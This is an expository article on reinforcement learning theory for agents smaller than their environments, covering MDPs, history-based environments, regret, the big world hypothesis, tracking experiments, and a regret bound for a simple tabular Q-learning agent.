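# Agents smaller than their environments in reinforcement learning theory

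## How reinforcement learning describes an agent and its world

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act well from the consequences of its actions. The agent, usually a computer program, acts on an environment, observes what follows, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. Programs have learned backgammon, Go and Atari video games this way. Most of the theory behind them assumes that an agent with enough time can find the best possible behaviour for its environment, and the theorems concern how long that takes.

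The assumption suits a board game, but it suits a city or the World Wide Web much less well, because any program working there is tiny compared with its surroundings. Since about 2021, researchers, many of them at Stanford, the University of Alberta and Google DeepMind, have built mathematical models that start from the premise that the agent is much smaller than its environment, which some of them call the big world hypothesis. The models are also relevant to embedded agency, the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about and act in. All of these models modify a standard formal description, which an example with two coins is enough to introduce.

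### Two coins

An agent has two coins in front of it, each with its own fixed and unknown chance of landing heads. At every step it chooses one coin and tosses it. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to fix their notation. The *actions* are the two choices, 1 and 2. The *observations* are the two results, 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Everything that has happened up to time t forms the *history*:

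H(t) = (A(0), O(1), A(1), O(2), …, A(t−1), O(t))

If the agent tosses coin 1 three times and gets heads, heads, tails, its history is (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0), with actions and observations alternating. A *reward* function maps experience to a number that the agent should maximize. Here, each head earns 1 and each tail earns 0. A *policy* π gives the probability of each action after every history. "Always toss coin 2" is a policy, and so is "toss whichever coin has the better record".

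The second policy needs a way to estimate each coin's chance of heads from its record. If the designer initially treats every bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely, Bayes' rule gives an estimate equal to the coin's share of heads after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the real results. After the three tosses above, the estimate is 3/5 for coin 1 and 1/2 for coin 2, which is untried. An agent that always picks the coin with the higher estimate may keep tossing coin 1 forever, even if coin 2 lands heads nine times in ten, so a good learner must sometimes give up a likely reward to find out more.

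### Starting from the environment's state

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer and colleagues, 2020) gives the textbook definition of an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function p, a reward function r, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. At each step the agent sees the current state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). It aims to maximise the expected value of its return, R(t+1) + γR(t+2) + γ²R(t+3) + …. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 10.

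The name comes from the Markov property: the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future. A backgammon position has this property, since the chances of winning from it do not depend on how the pieces got there. The assumption is very useful because every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy that picks a single fixed action in each state, and a method called dynamic programming can compute it. When the biases of the coins are known, choosing between them is a trivial case with one state, and the optimal policy is always to toss the better coin.

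Often the agent cannot see the state. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds a function x(o | s) that generates an observation o from the hidden state s. The agent has to form a belief about that state from its history. With the coins, the hidden state is the pair of biases, and the running counts of heads and tails encode the belief.

In both models, theorists first specify the environment's states, then define policies, values and optimality in terms of them. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) calls this habit the "environment spotlight" and observes that the field has a standard model of an environment but no standard model of an agent. A popular algorithm such as Q-learning, which estimates how much return each action will bring in each state, is one particular agent rather than a general model of agents.

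This order of work is awkward for an agent much smaller than its environment. The usual guarantees of efficient learning weaken as the number of environment states grows, and Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021) point out in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* that this number is effectively infinite in a complex environment. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) object less to the MDP itself than to the assumptions that usually accompany it, above all that an agent can restart the environment or return to states it has left. Their counterexample is that someone who has read their sentence can never return to the state of not having read it. Switching to a POMDP leaves the assumptions about restarting and returning in place.

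### Starting from the history

The alternative keeps the actions and observations and drops the states. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define an environment as a function

e : H × A → Δ(O)

where H is the set of all finite histories, A the set of actions, and Δ(O) the set of probability distributions over observations. Given a history and an action, the function returns the chance of each possible next observation. There may well be an environment state behind it, meaning whatever the environment needs in order to produce that observation, but nobody has to name it. Every MDP and POMDP fits this form, so the change loses no problems. It does remove restrictions. Dong and colleagues no longer need the latest observation and action to settle the odds of the next observation, or the environment to start afresh from time to time. Nor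 do they assume that anyone could measure the best policy's performance within a manageable period.

A theorist can treat the coins' biases as fixed unknown numbers, so that coin 1 has the same chance of heads whatever the history. Alternatively, the theorist can average over the designer's uncertainty about the biases, so that the chance of heads is 3/5, as computed above, and changes with each further toss of that coin. Kumar and colleagues explain that the two descriptions generate indistinguishable observations, and they prefer the second because it commits them to no hidden structure. Whether an agent is "learning about a fixed thing" therefore depends partly on how one describes the environment.

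Ten tosses allow 4¹⁰ histories, about a million, and an agent never meets the same one twice, because its history only gets longer. The definition is so general that nothing in it guarantees that the future will resemble the past, so no theorem can guarantee that learning helps in every environment. Bowling and Elelimy accept this and look for statements that hold in hindsight. Research on slot-machine problems has long used statements of this kind, which say that the agent did nearly as well as the best single machine would have done over the same run.

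### What the agent keeps

No real machine can store an ever-growing history or reread it at every step. A practical agent works from a summary, its *agent state*, which Kumar and colleagues write as U(t). The agent chooses its action from U(t) alone and then updates the summary:

U(t+1) = ψ(U(t), A(t), O(t+1))

The function ψ may involve chance. It uses only the old summary, the latest action and the latest observation, so any information it drops is lost unless a later observation provides it again.

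In the coin problem, four counts can replace the history. Each toss adds one to one of the counts, and the agent loses only the order of the tosses, which it doesn't need. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) gives a larger example, a simplified version of the deep Q-network, a program that learned to play Atari games. Its agent state includes the last few screen images, the weights of a neural network, and a buffer of past experience. The term "agent state" therefore covers learned parameters as well as memory in the everyday sense. The agent state is different from the environment state. In the coin problem, the agent state is the four counts, and the environment state is the pair of biases, which the agent never sees.

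Even four counts eventually outgrow any fixed amount of memory. After a million tosses, a single count may need twenty bits. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) defines a *bounded agent* as one whose agent state can take only finitely many values. If each count gets four bits, the agent has 16⁴ = 65,536 possible states. Once a count reaches its maximum, the designer has to choose between ignoring new tosses and shrinking the old totals.

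Requiring an agent to update its summary step by step rules out some summaries, even very short ones. For example, in a history of coin tosses, the result of the toss halfway through is a single bit, but an agent must store about half of everything it has seen to keep that bit up to date.

### Regret and the end of learning

*Regret* is the shortfall in reward compared with a chosen standard of behaviour. If a reference policy earns λ per step on average, then the regret over T steps, in the version that Dong and colleagues use, is

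Regret(T) = E[(λ − R(1)) + (λ − R(2)) + … + (λ − R(T))]

where E stands for the expected value. Suppose the coins land heads with probability 0.5 and 0.8, and the standard is to toss the better one every time, so that λ = 0.8. An agent that spends 100 tosses on the worse coin and otherwise tosses the better one has an expected regret of 100 × 0.3 = 30. Spread over 1,000 tosses that is 0.03 per toss; over a million it is 0.00003. An agent that picks at random loses 0.15 per toss for ever. When regret per step shrinks to nothing, the usual view is that the agent is "done" with learning.

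This verdict depends on the standard. A rival that could foresee how both coins will land would get a head on 90% of its tosses, and an agent that has settled on the better coin would permanently fall short of that rival by 0.1 per toss. Kumar and colleagues therefore ask that a useful standard be based on knowledge an agent can acquire in reasonable time. Bowling and Elelimy define regret without the optimal policy. At each history the agent reaches, they compare its expected return from there with what it would have earned by altering its policy in some fixed way, and they average the differences. This kind of regret can show whether an agent is adapting well, but it cannot in general rank one agent above another, because two agents reach different histories.

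In practice, engineers have built agents that finish learning before they are put to use. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern "train-then-fix". The Go program AlphaGo, for example, learned beforehand and played its famous match with its policy frozen. They grant that this is sometimes right, as with a checkers program that has provably solved its game and would not get better results from further learning. Abel and colleagues, in defining continual reinforcement learning, credit Mark Ring's 1994 doctoral thesis with first exploring the contrary idea, that an agent keeps learning for its whole life.

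### Measuring information

Several of the newer models measure in bits what an agent knows or fails to know. The basic quantity is *entropy*, the uncertainty about a random variable X:

ℍ(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, since its result is rarely surprising. Some authors use natural logarithms and measure entropy in nats; one bit is about 0.69 nats.

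*Mutual information* is the amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another: 𝕀(X; Y) = ℍ(X) − ℍ(X | Y), where ℍ(X | Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Suppose an agent receives one of two coins at random, one landing heads 90% of the time and the other 10%. Its uncertainty about which coin it holds is 1 bit. After one toss the agent can be 90% sure, which reduces the uncertainty by 0.53 bits to 0.47. A second toss reduces it by a further 0.21 bits on average. This further reduction is the *conditional* mutual information between the coin and the second toss, given the first.

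The *KL divergence* measures the cost of forecasting with probabilities Q when the true ones are P:

d(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ (P(x) / Q(x))

The KL divergence is 0.53 bits per toss when the forecast is 50% heads and the coin lands heads 90% of the time. It is 0.74 bits when the forecast is 90% heads and the coin is fair. The divergence is zero only if the forecast matches the true probabilities, and it is infinite if the forecast rules out something that can happen. The figure 0.53 appears twice because mutual information equals the average KL divergence between one's beliefs after seeing the evidence and one's beliefs before.

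These quantities explain why learning usually ends. Suppose an ideal forecaster predicts tosses of the mystery coin, and a rival who knows which coin it is does the same. Each is scored by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result. The ideal forecaster's expected regret relative to the rival is 0.53 bits on the first toss and 0.21 on the second, and the total never exceeds 1 bit, the entropy of the coin's identity. Kumar and colleagues show more generally that average regret over T steps in such prediction problems is at most ℍ(χ)/T, where χ is whatever there is to learn. This bound applies to a forecaster that uses its whole history. A forecaster that keeps only the latest toss has an expected regret of 0.21 bits on every toss after the first, even though the coin never changes.

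### Four ways of being small

An agent can be small by remembering only the latest toss. The literature covers at least four ways to be small, and a theorem about one may not hold for another.

An agent may be small in the sense that it observes little of its environment. Khetarpal and colleagues describe a view that much of the apparent change in the world comes from things the agent doesn't observe. People, for example, live among huge numbers of others who change their behaviour for unseen reasons. If somebody occasionally swaps the coins without the agent seeing, the agent has to keep learning even if its memory and speed are unlimited. Partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs) were designed to model this kind of limitation.

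A bounded agent can store only a limited amount of information, and game theorists found early on that such a limit can change which behaviour is rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, though both do better if both cooperate. When players without memory limits know how many rounds they will play, the only equilibrium is to betray in every round. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) cites Neyman's theorem that an essentially cooperative equilibrium exists if each player is a machine whose number of internal states is less than exponential in the number of rounds.

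An agent may be capable of only a little computation. Herbert Simon argued from the 1950s on that real decision-makers have limited time and ability to deliberate, and he proposed studying "bounded rationality". His agents typically search until they find an option that meets a preset aspiration level. Russell and Subramanian wanted a more precise standard and applied it to programs instead of choices. A bounded-optimal agent runs the program with the highest expected utility among all those its machine can run. Suppose a machine has three decision procedures, of quality 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, which take two, five and seven seconds. If an answer is due in six seconds, the best program runs only the middle procedure, because the third would finish too late.

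An agent might have enough storage to keep its entire history but only enough computation to consult a few entries per step. Kumar and colleagues allow for this case but argue that in practical designs a larger memory takes more computation to search, so a limit on computation also limits how much the agent can usefully retain.

Finally, an agent may be part of its environment. The formulas above treat the agent and the environment as separate functions that interact only through actions and observations. But a real program runs on hardware inside the world it acts on, and its computations are events in that world. Behdin and colleagues point to recent work by Lewandowski and others on agents of this kind, whose capacity is finite because they are inside something larger. The theorist therefore doesn't have to choose and impose a limit, as with a bounded agent.

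## The big world hypothesis and the case for endless learning

In the coin problem, the designer chose to give each counter only four bits, and a designer with more resources could give it more. Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed think that for many problems no amount of resources would be enough. The central claim of their 2024 paper *The Big World Hypothesis*, as quoted in lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh, is that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment". The claim doesn't cover every problem, so a small game like noughts and crosses doesn't refute it.

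Javed stated the idea more precisely in a talk summarised by Amii (2023), the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute. In a big world, the agent cannot represent the optimal policy, or the value of each state under it, even with infinite data. Unlike most statistical errors, the resulting error does not go away as data accumulate. For example, if a straight line is fitted to the curve y = x² between 0 and 10, the best line by least squares is off by as much as 16.7, however many points one collects. Over any stretch of length 1, the best line is never off by more than 0.17, but each stretch needs a different line.

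In the 2026 Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton concludes that because no approximation will be good everywhere, an agent should keep fitting one to the part of the world it is in. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) describes such a world as ever-changing from the agent's perspective. If an agent approximates a parabola with a line, for example, the best line changes as the agent moves along the curve, even though the curve itself stays fixed.

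### Why bigger computers might not help

Sutton and Javed doubt that better computers will close the gap, mainly because the world contains other agents. Javed points out that the two largest AI systems at any date cannot model each other, since they are equally complex. If each has n bits of memory, an exact copy of the other's state would fill all n bits and leave none for deciding what to do. The same is true if n doubles for both. Better hardware also brings better sensors, and a program that can take in video has to make distinctions that a program limited to still pictures does not.

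This is a good argument against perfect prediction, but a weaker argument that agents will lack the capacity for their tasks, because few tasks require a complete model of anybody. For example, a cashier can serve hundreds of customers a day while knowing almost nothing about them.

### The case for simple solutions

Many real problems may have simple solutions, which a large enough agent can represent with capacity left over. For example, the addition method children learn at school works for any two numbers of up to twenty digits, although there are 10⁴⁰ such pairs. The number of states in an environment is therefore a poor guide to how large an agent has to be.

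Spare capacity also makes training easier. Researchers call a neural network over-parameterised when it has more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its data. Such networks are often easier to train than small ones because many different settings of the weights will work. Since designers don't have to ration capacity, their main concern is generalisation, which means finding a solution that fits past experience and also works on new cases. Once the agent has found one, it can stop learning. In one of the two-coin problems that Kumar and colleagues describe, the agent learns all there is to learn from a single toss of the unfamiliar coin.

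Self-driving cars are a harder case, since they share the road with people. Sonya Huang, one of Sequoia's interviewers, told Sutton and Javed that several newer companies train their cars mainly in simulation, and that this seems to work. Javed answered that large teams of engineers had to build those simulators, compare them with the road and repair them, and asked why the agent couldn't do that itself. Sutton added that something unexpected will still happen once the car is driving. Javed concedes a good deal here, because if engineers can make the difference between simulator and road acceptably small, the finished driver may need little further learning. The size of the world would then mostly explain why the driver took so much work to build.

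### Tracking in a world that never changes

Nearly everyone agrees that an agent should keep adapting when its environment changes, but continual adaptation can also help in a fixed environment. *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (Sutton, Koop and Silver, 2007) gives examples in which an agent does better by *tracking*, or continually adjusting an approximate solution to current conditions, than by converging, or settling on the best solution it can represent. These are counterexamples to the common assumption that an agent in a fixed environment should converge.

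Their Black and White problem has twenty squares in a ring, ten black and ten white, with each colour in one unbroken block. At each step a walker looks at the colour of its square with probability 1/2, and otherwise moves one square left or right at random. Before each look, a learner forecasts the colour. It cannot see where the walker is, and it has a single adjustable weight w, from which it computes the probability of white:

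y = 1 / (1 + e^(−w))

After looking, the agent changes the weight to w + α(z − y), where z is 1 for white and 0 for black, and α is the *step size*.

A converging learner shrinks α over time, and its weight settles at 0. It then always forecasts a 50% chance of white. No fixed weight can do better, and its loss is one bit per look on the logarithmic score from the coin examples.

A tracking learner keeps α large. With α = 5, one white square raises the forecast from 50% to 92%, a second raises it to 95%, and the next black square drops it to 14%. These large swings help because the walker moves slowly compared with the size of the blocks. It shifts by 0.58 squares on average between looks, and a shift of d squares lands in the other block with probability d/10, so the next colour matches the last one about 94% of the time. Even though the squares never change, a forecaster that always gave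 94% to the last colour seen would have a loss of only 0.32 bits per look, less than a third of the loss from converging.

This works only if the learner is small. If it had a weight for each of the twenty squares and could see the walker's position, it would soon predict every colour perfectly and could stop learning. Successive observations also have to resemble each other, a property that Sutton and his co-authors call temporal coherence. If the walker looked only once every ten steps, successive colours would match about 80% of the time, and tracking would gain less. In a third experiment, they let the learner adjust its step size, α, from experience. It settled between roughly 4.5 and 5, near the value with the lowest loss. Juneja (2020) notes in a review of the paper that without temporal coherence, adjusting the step size brought no significant advantage.

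A short calculation shows how the two conditions differ. Suppose the quantity to be forecast varies around its long-run average with variance σ², and successive values have correlation ρ. An agent that always predicts the average has a mean squared error of σ². An agent that adjusts this prediction by ρ times the latest value's deviation from the average has an error of σ²(1 − ρ²), so adapting reduces the error by ρ²σ². A larger agent can permanently account for more of the variation, which reduces σ². Believers in simple solutions expect σ² to become negligible, while Javed and Sutton expect that on many problems it won't. But even if σ² stays large, a small agent would gain nothing from this kind of endless adjustment in a vast world without temporal coherence, where ρ is zero.

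The 2007 paper repeats the comparison with Go on a 5 × 5 board. Each of the 25 points is empty, black or white, which allows up to 850 billion arrangements, far too many to evaluate one by one. Both programs therefore judged a position by a weighted sum of its features. They set the weights by temporal-difference learning, which moves the estimated value of each position towards the estimate for the position that follows. The converging program learned from self-play before the match and then kept its weights fixed. The tracking program went on learning during the match, from self-play games that started at the current position. It won more of their games, despite having somewhat less training experience. Juneja mentions positions in which only the tracking program found the right move, although both used the same features. For example, a stone in the centre may be valuable in most games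 but useless in the current one, and fixed weights can only reflect its average value.

The Go result is harder to interpret than the ring, because the tracking program does extra work at every move and has a perfect simulator in the rules of the game. Part of its advantage may come simply from looking ahead, which AlphaGo did with a frozen policy. *Temporal difference search* (Silver, Sutton and Müller, 2012) offers some evidence that the learning matters too. Its program used no explicit search tree, yet on the 9 × 9 board it beat a basic form of Monte-Carlo tree search, the standard method of looking ahead through simulated games, when both ran the same number of simulations.

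Another reason to track in a fixed environment applies to large agents as well as small ones. *Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* points out that an agent improving its policy keeps changing the values it is trying to learn, since a state's value depends on what the agent will do next. This reason no longer applies once the policy stops improving.

Tracking also has drawbacks. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that tracking algorithms adapt faster after a change but have no convergence guarantees. The learner with α = 5 would also forecast a fair coin very badly. After a single head, it would give another head a 92% probability. That forecast has an average log loss of 1.9 bits, compared with 1 bit for a constant 50% forecast.

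### Designing and testing small agents

When capacity is always short, any capacity an agent uses on one part of its task is unavailable for the rest. Javed concluded in the 2023 talk that the promising algorithms for big worlds are those that learn continually and need little computation. He also argued that algorithms that work well in over-parameterised agents can fail in small ones, and the ring example shows how. Shrinking the step size does no harm to a learner that has twenty weights and can see the walker's position. The same rule makes the learner with one weight lose two-thirds of a bit on every observation, so a researcher who tested only the larger learner would recommend the wrong rule for the smaller one.

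The usual practice of freezing an agent before testing it causes a similar problem. If the tracking learner is frozen just after it has seen two white squares, it will forecast 95% white forever, with an average loss of 2.2 bits per look. It would score far worse on the test than the converging learner, although it performs much better when it can keep learning.

Javed's talk included a protocol for comparing algorithms under big-world conditions. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) argues that existing synthetic benchmarks are inadequate because their data shift unnaturally and they poorly reproduce the relation between a small agent and a big world. It proposes two requirements for better benchmarks, which should still allow quick, small-scale experiments. A simulated world has to fit inside a computer, so the practical way to make it relatively big is to make the agent small. Lewandowski,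 Ramesh and colleagues object in *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) that explicit limits on the agent can be ad hoc, and they start instead from an agent computed inside its world.

Agents can also learn to use less computation. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation*, Orenstein, Chen and colleagues (2025) modified a deep Q-network so that it chose how long to repeat each action before deciding again, and they subtracted a small penalty from its reward for every decision. The modified network averaged 3.6 decisions per second of play, compared with the standard network's 12. After the same number of training decisions, it scored higher on 75% of 46 Atari games, with a largest improvement of 487% and a largest loss of 30%. Because it decided less often, it also trained on more play, which may partly explain the higher scores, though the games where it cut decisions most were not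 reliably the ones where it improved. The experiment supports designing agents for scarce computation, but it does not settle whether they should ever stop learning.

### The Alberta programme

Javed and Sutton's paper named an idea that their colleagues already took for granted and that, according to Sutton, had been around Alberta for five or ten years. In 2020, Javed argued in a master's thesis, *Learning Online-Aware Representations using Neural Networks*, that tracking in a temporally coherent world can beat a fixed solution. Javed also regretted how little progress researchers had made on robust online learning methods. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) then centred a research programme on long-lived agents that learn to predict and control their sensory signals in "a vastly more complex world".

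The plan has twelve steps. Sutton considers the second, continual deep learning, almost the most important, because it would let an agent keep its model of the world up to date. The later steps concern abstractions, such as thinking of a flight between two cities as one action instead of millions of muscle movements.

The main obstacle is *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network adjusts all its weights to fit one new example and can ruin much of what it had learned before. Sutton calls this "totally curable" and proposes two remedies. The first is to give every weight its own step size and have the network learn these step sizes, so that most weights barely move when a new example arrives. This extends to a whole network what the 2007 paper did for a single weight. The second is to keep proposing new features. Ordinary training starts from random weights and uses backpropagation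 to work out how each weight contributed to an error. Sutton thinks this training uses up the variety that the random weights provide. Continual backprop therefore keeps adding units with new random weights, and ordinary training then tests whether they are useful.

Sutton has more recently applied the same ideas to the AI industry. As Rafiee and Sutton summarise it, Silver and Sutton argued in 2025 that an agent's data must improve along with its abilities, which is possible only if the data come from the agent's own experience. Constantin reported in July 2026 (*Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*) that Sutton had left Keen, programmer John Carmack's company, to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. Javed is a co-founder of the new company, Oak Lab. Sutton and Javed are aiming for a trillion parameters on that power. Javed admits this is impossible with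 today's memory chips but thinks it will be feasible in five to ten years.

### Large models with fixed weights

Large language models are the obvious evidence against the case for endless learning. Their developers train them on an enormous body of text, refine them, and release them with fixed weights. These models now carry out long and varied tasks, and they work at expert level in parts of mathematics and programming. Sutton told Sequoia that nobody could possibly claim to get PhD-level expertise out of something that no longer learns, which is already wrong if taken at face value.

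Sutton's better reply is that the rules of games and mathematics are known, so a program can work out what a move or a proof step leads to without first learning how its world behaves. He sees no comparable success at learning a model of an unfamiliar world and then planning with it, though he allows that somebody might find a counterexample. He comes close to granting that mathematics is a small world in the relevant sense, with a short list of rules and an endless supply of problems. His reply fits programming less well, because an AI model working on unfamiliar software has to learn how that software behaves as it goes along.

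It does this in its *context*, the text it reads before producing each new piece of output. The context holds the user's instructions, the files the model has opened and the results of its earlier actions, and many systems also save notes to an external memory. Huang suggested to Sutton and Javed that skills common to everybody might belong in the weights and personal details in the context. Javed accepted that context changes a model's state and that the model has learned to use it, but insisted that the weights must be able to change as well. His example was people who lose the sense of how their body is positioned. At first they cannot walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet, which means replacing something that had been true for decades.

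The 2007 experiments don't settle this disagreement. In the Black and White problem, the weight is the learner's only memory, so the learner can register the last colour only by changing the weight. A program with frozen weights and one slot of memory could do just as well by following the fixed rule "give 94% to the colour in the slot". Agent state includes both memory and learned parameters, so a language model with frozen weights and a growing context constantly changes its agent state. The ring is evidence that a small agent's state should keep changing, but not that the changes should be in the weights. Whether a model that adapts only in its context is still learning depends on the formal definition of continual learning.

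A fixed rule can adapt only to a limited extent, however. If the colours on the ring began to alternate from one look to the next, the rule "same as last time" would be wrong on every look, while a learner that could revise the rule would recover. Large models can follow far richer rules, and a model might well detect the alternation in its context and change its forecast. Sutton doubts that this goes far enough. Building a language model involved forming an immense number of new concepts by adjusting weights, and he thinks it is a mistake for that to happen only once.

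The weights do change between versions, but not while a version is in use. Huang gave the example of Cursor, whose programming assistant includes models that the company updates using data from its users' activity. Javed agreed that this is continual learning but called it inefficient, because Cursor collects data from thousands or millions of users and makes one update for all of them, whereas he wants to teach his own copy something specific. Seen this way, the company and its models together track the world, though slowly and with people deciding what to learn. This fits the big world hypothesis, but less strongly than it might seem to, because developers would also replace their models in an unchanging world if they knew how to make better ones.

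Sutton does not oppose scale in general. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argued that methods that use growing computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge. He considers language models both an example of this and a warning, because they learned from the internet using enormous amounts of computation, but he expects the limited supply of human text to hold them back. When Huang asked whether artificial data could make up the shortage, Sutton called the idea "a big mistake", because a program that generates data can only generate a small world. Javed added that human experts still have to judge which artificial data are good.

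A direct test would compare a frozen model that has a good external memory with a model that updates its own weights, giving both the same stream of experience and the same computing budget for months. Javed does not expect the model that updates its weights to win soon. He thinks results will almost certainly get worse before they get better, and that the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept this. If he is right, poor early results from Oak Lab would be only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

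## A simple learner in an arbitrarily complex environment

Tracking helped small learners on a ring of twenty squares and on a Go board, but those examples guarantee nothing about other environments. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (final version 2022), Dong and colleagues sought a guarantee of what an agent can achieve with very limited resources. They describe an algorithm that learns with a small table and prove a limit on how much reward it can lose in any environment, however complicated. In *Beyond the Markov Property*, Abel and Herrmann (2025) discuss this result alongside AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, which has unlimited computing power and weighs up every possible environment, starting with the simplest.

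### A service station with a reputation

The running example is a service station that holds one customer at a time. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. While a customer is there, the agent chooses at every step between slow service, which is free and finishes the job with probability 1/2, and fast service, which costs $0.50 and always finishes it. Arrivals depend on the station's reputation. If each of the last twelve customers waited only one step, a new customer arrives as soon as there is room. Otherwise, the chance of an arrival drops to about 10% per step.

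Always serving customers fast earns 50 cents a step, and always serving them slowly earns about 9 cents. But if an agent starts with slow service and tries a little fast service, its profits fall, because at least one of the last twelve customers will almost always have waited. Dong and colleagues show that an agent that follows the slope of its average reward never leaves slow service.

Their own agent keeps only one bit about its situation, whether a customer is present. It doesn't record how long earlier customers waited, so the same bit can precede very different futures. Lu and colleagues call this part of the agent state the *situational state*. They call what the agent has learned the *epistemic state*, and anything else it needs for its calculations, such as a clock, the *algorithmic state*.

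### How the agent learns

The agent's knowledge consists of two tables. For each situational state s and action a, the entry Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes a now and acts well afterwards, and N(s, a) counts how often it has tried a in s. At every step the agent takes the action with the highest Q in its current state, breaking ties at random. It then adds one to the count, works out its new situational state s′ by a fixed rule, and corrects the entry it has just used:

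Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) + β/√N(s, a)]

Without the last term, this is ordinary Q-learning. The reward r plus the discounted value of the next state gives a new estimate, and the step size α sets how far the old entry moves towards it. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The discount factor is γ = 1 − 1/τ, where τ is the *planning horizon*, roughly how many steps ahead the agent considers. A reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of τ, so the agent caps each entry at τ.

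The last term is an optimism bonus. In the simplest version of the algorithm, every entry starts at τ, the highest possible value, which encourages the agent to try untested actions. The bonus then keeps the entry from falling too quickly. The bonus shrinks at the same rate as random errors in an average, so after 100 tries it is a tenth of what it was after the first. Optimism is safer than pessimism because an agent that overrates an action will take it and discover the error, while one that underrates an action may never try it again, as in the two-coin example.

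On the Nth try, the step size is α = (1 + 2τ)/(N + 2τ), where τ is the horizon. With a horizon of 10, it is 1 on the first try, 0.7 on the tenth and 0.175 on the hundredth. An ordinary average would use 1/N, or 0.01 on the hundredth try. That would give early experience too much weight, because each new estimate relies on the entry for the next state, which is badly wrong at first. In an ordinary average, one early error contributes a share of 1/N to every later version of the entry, and these shares add up without limit. With the larger step sizes, they add up to 1 + 1/(2τ) times the error, and discounting multiplies any error passed from one entry to another by 1 − 1/τ. For a horizon of 10, the product is 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, so errors shrink as they spread through the table.

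### Looking further ahead over time

The agent's goal is a high long-run average reward, but short-run results can be misleading. Dong and colleagues define the *averaging time* m of a policy as the smallest number such that, for every T, the policy's expected average reward over the next T steps is within m/T of its long-run average, whatever happened before. Suppose the station has just kept a customer waiting and switches to fast service for good. It must serve twelve customers quickly to restore its reputation, and they arrive about ten steps apart. For roughly 120 steps it earns about 5 cents a step instead of 50, which leaves it $54 behind, so m is about 54.

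A discounted value divided by τ can differ from the long-run average by as much as m/τ. To be sure of judging fast service to within a cent per step, the agent would need a horizon of about 5,400 steps. However, longer horizons make the estimates noisier and require a larger bonus. For a fixed horizon, the two main terms in the regret bound grow like τ^(3/2) · √T and (m/τ) · T. Lengthening the horizon increases the first term and reduces the second. They balance when τ is about T^(1/5), and both then grow like T^(4/5).

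Because the agent isn't given the length of its run in advance, it starts with a short horizon and lengthens it at steps 20, 40, 80, 160 and so on, setting it each time to the fifth root of the step number. The horizon reaches about 10 after 100,000 steps and about 100 after ten billion. At each change the agent raises all its Q entries by the increase in τ, which keeps them optimistic, and resets its counts. The next update to each entry then has a step size of 1 and overwrites the old value, so the agent in effect loses everything it learned before the change. Dong and colleagues call this impractical and say they did it only to simplify the proof.

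### The bound

For every policy π and every number of steps T, the agent's regret relative to π satisfies

Regret(T) ≤ (120 · √(S · A · ln(2T²)) + 5m) · T^(4/5) + 3D · T + (54 · S · A + 18 · ln T) · T^(1/5) + 2m⁵

Here S is the number of situational states and A is the number of actions, so the table has S · A entries. The averaging time of π is m. The *distortion* D measures how much reward-relevant information the situational state leaves out. The bound does not depend on the number of environment states. If we divide the bound by T, every term except 3D approaches zero as T grows, so in the long run the agent earns at most 3D less per step than π.

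The comparison policy π can be any policy, even one that remembers its whole history and was designed by someone who knows the environment perfectly, but the comparison is limited by the policy's averaging time m. Because of the term 2m⁵, the bound gives no useful guarantee relative to a policy until roughly m⁵ steps have passed, so doubling the averaging time multiplies the wait by 32. After T steps, the agent is therefore competing with policies whose averaging time is well below T^(1/5), a class that grows as T increases. Dong and colleagues suspect that a better algorithm could shorten the wait, but they conjecture that in some environments every agent would need about m³ steps.

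Earlier bounds typically depended on the time needed to evaluate the optimal policy, which could be infinite in a complex environment. With this bound, the designer can instead compare the learner with a less demanding policy, such as the best one that uses only the situational state. Dong and colleagues show that this policy earns at most D less per step than the best policy overall. If this policy's averaging time is finite, the learner's long-run loss relative to the true optimum is therefore at most 4D.

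The averaging time can easily be infinite, though, because it has to cover every possible history. For example, if a robot can wreck itself beyond repair, every policy that normally earns more than a wrecked robot has an infinite averaging time. The bound then allows infinite regret, so it only helps in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

### Why some loss never goes away

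To define distortion, take all the histories that lead to the same situational state, and compare the best discounted reward obtainable after taking a given action:

D(τ) = the largest value, over all s and a, of [highest Q*(h, a) − lowest Q*(h, a)]

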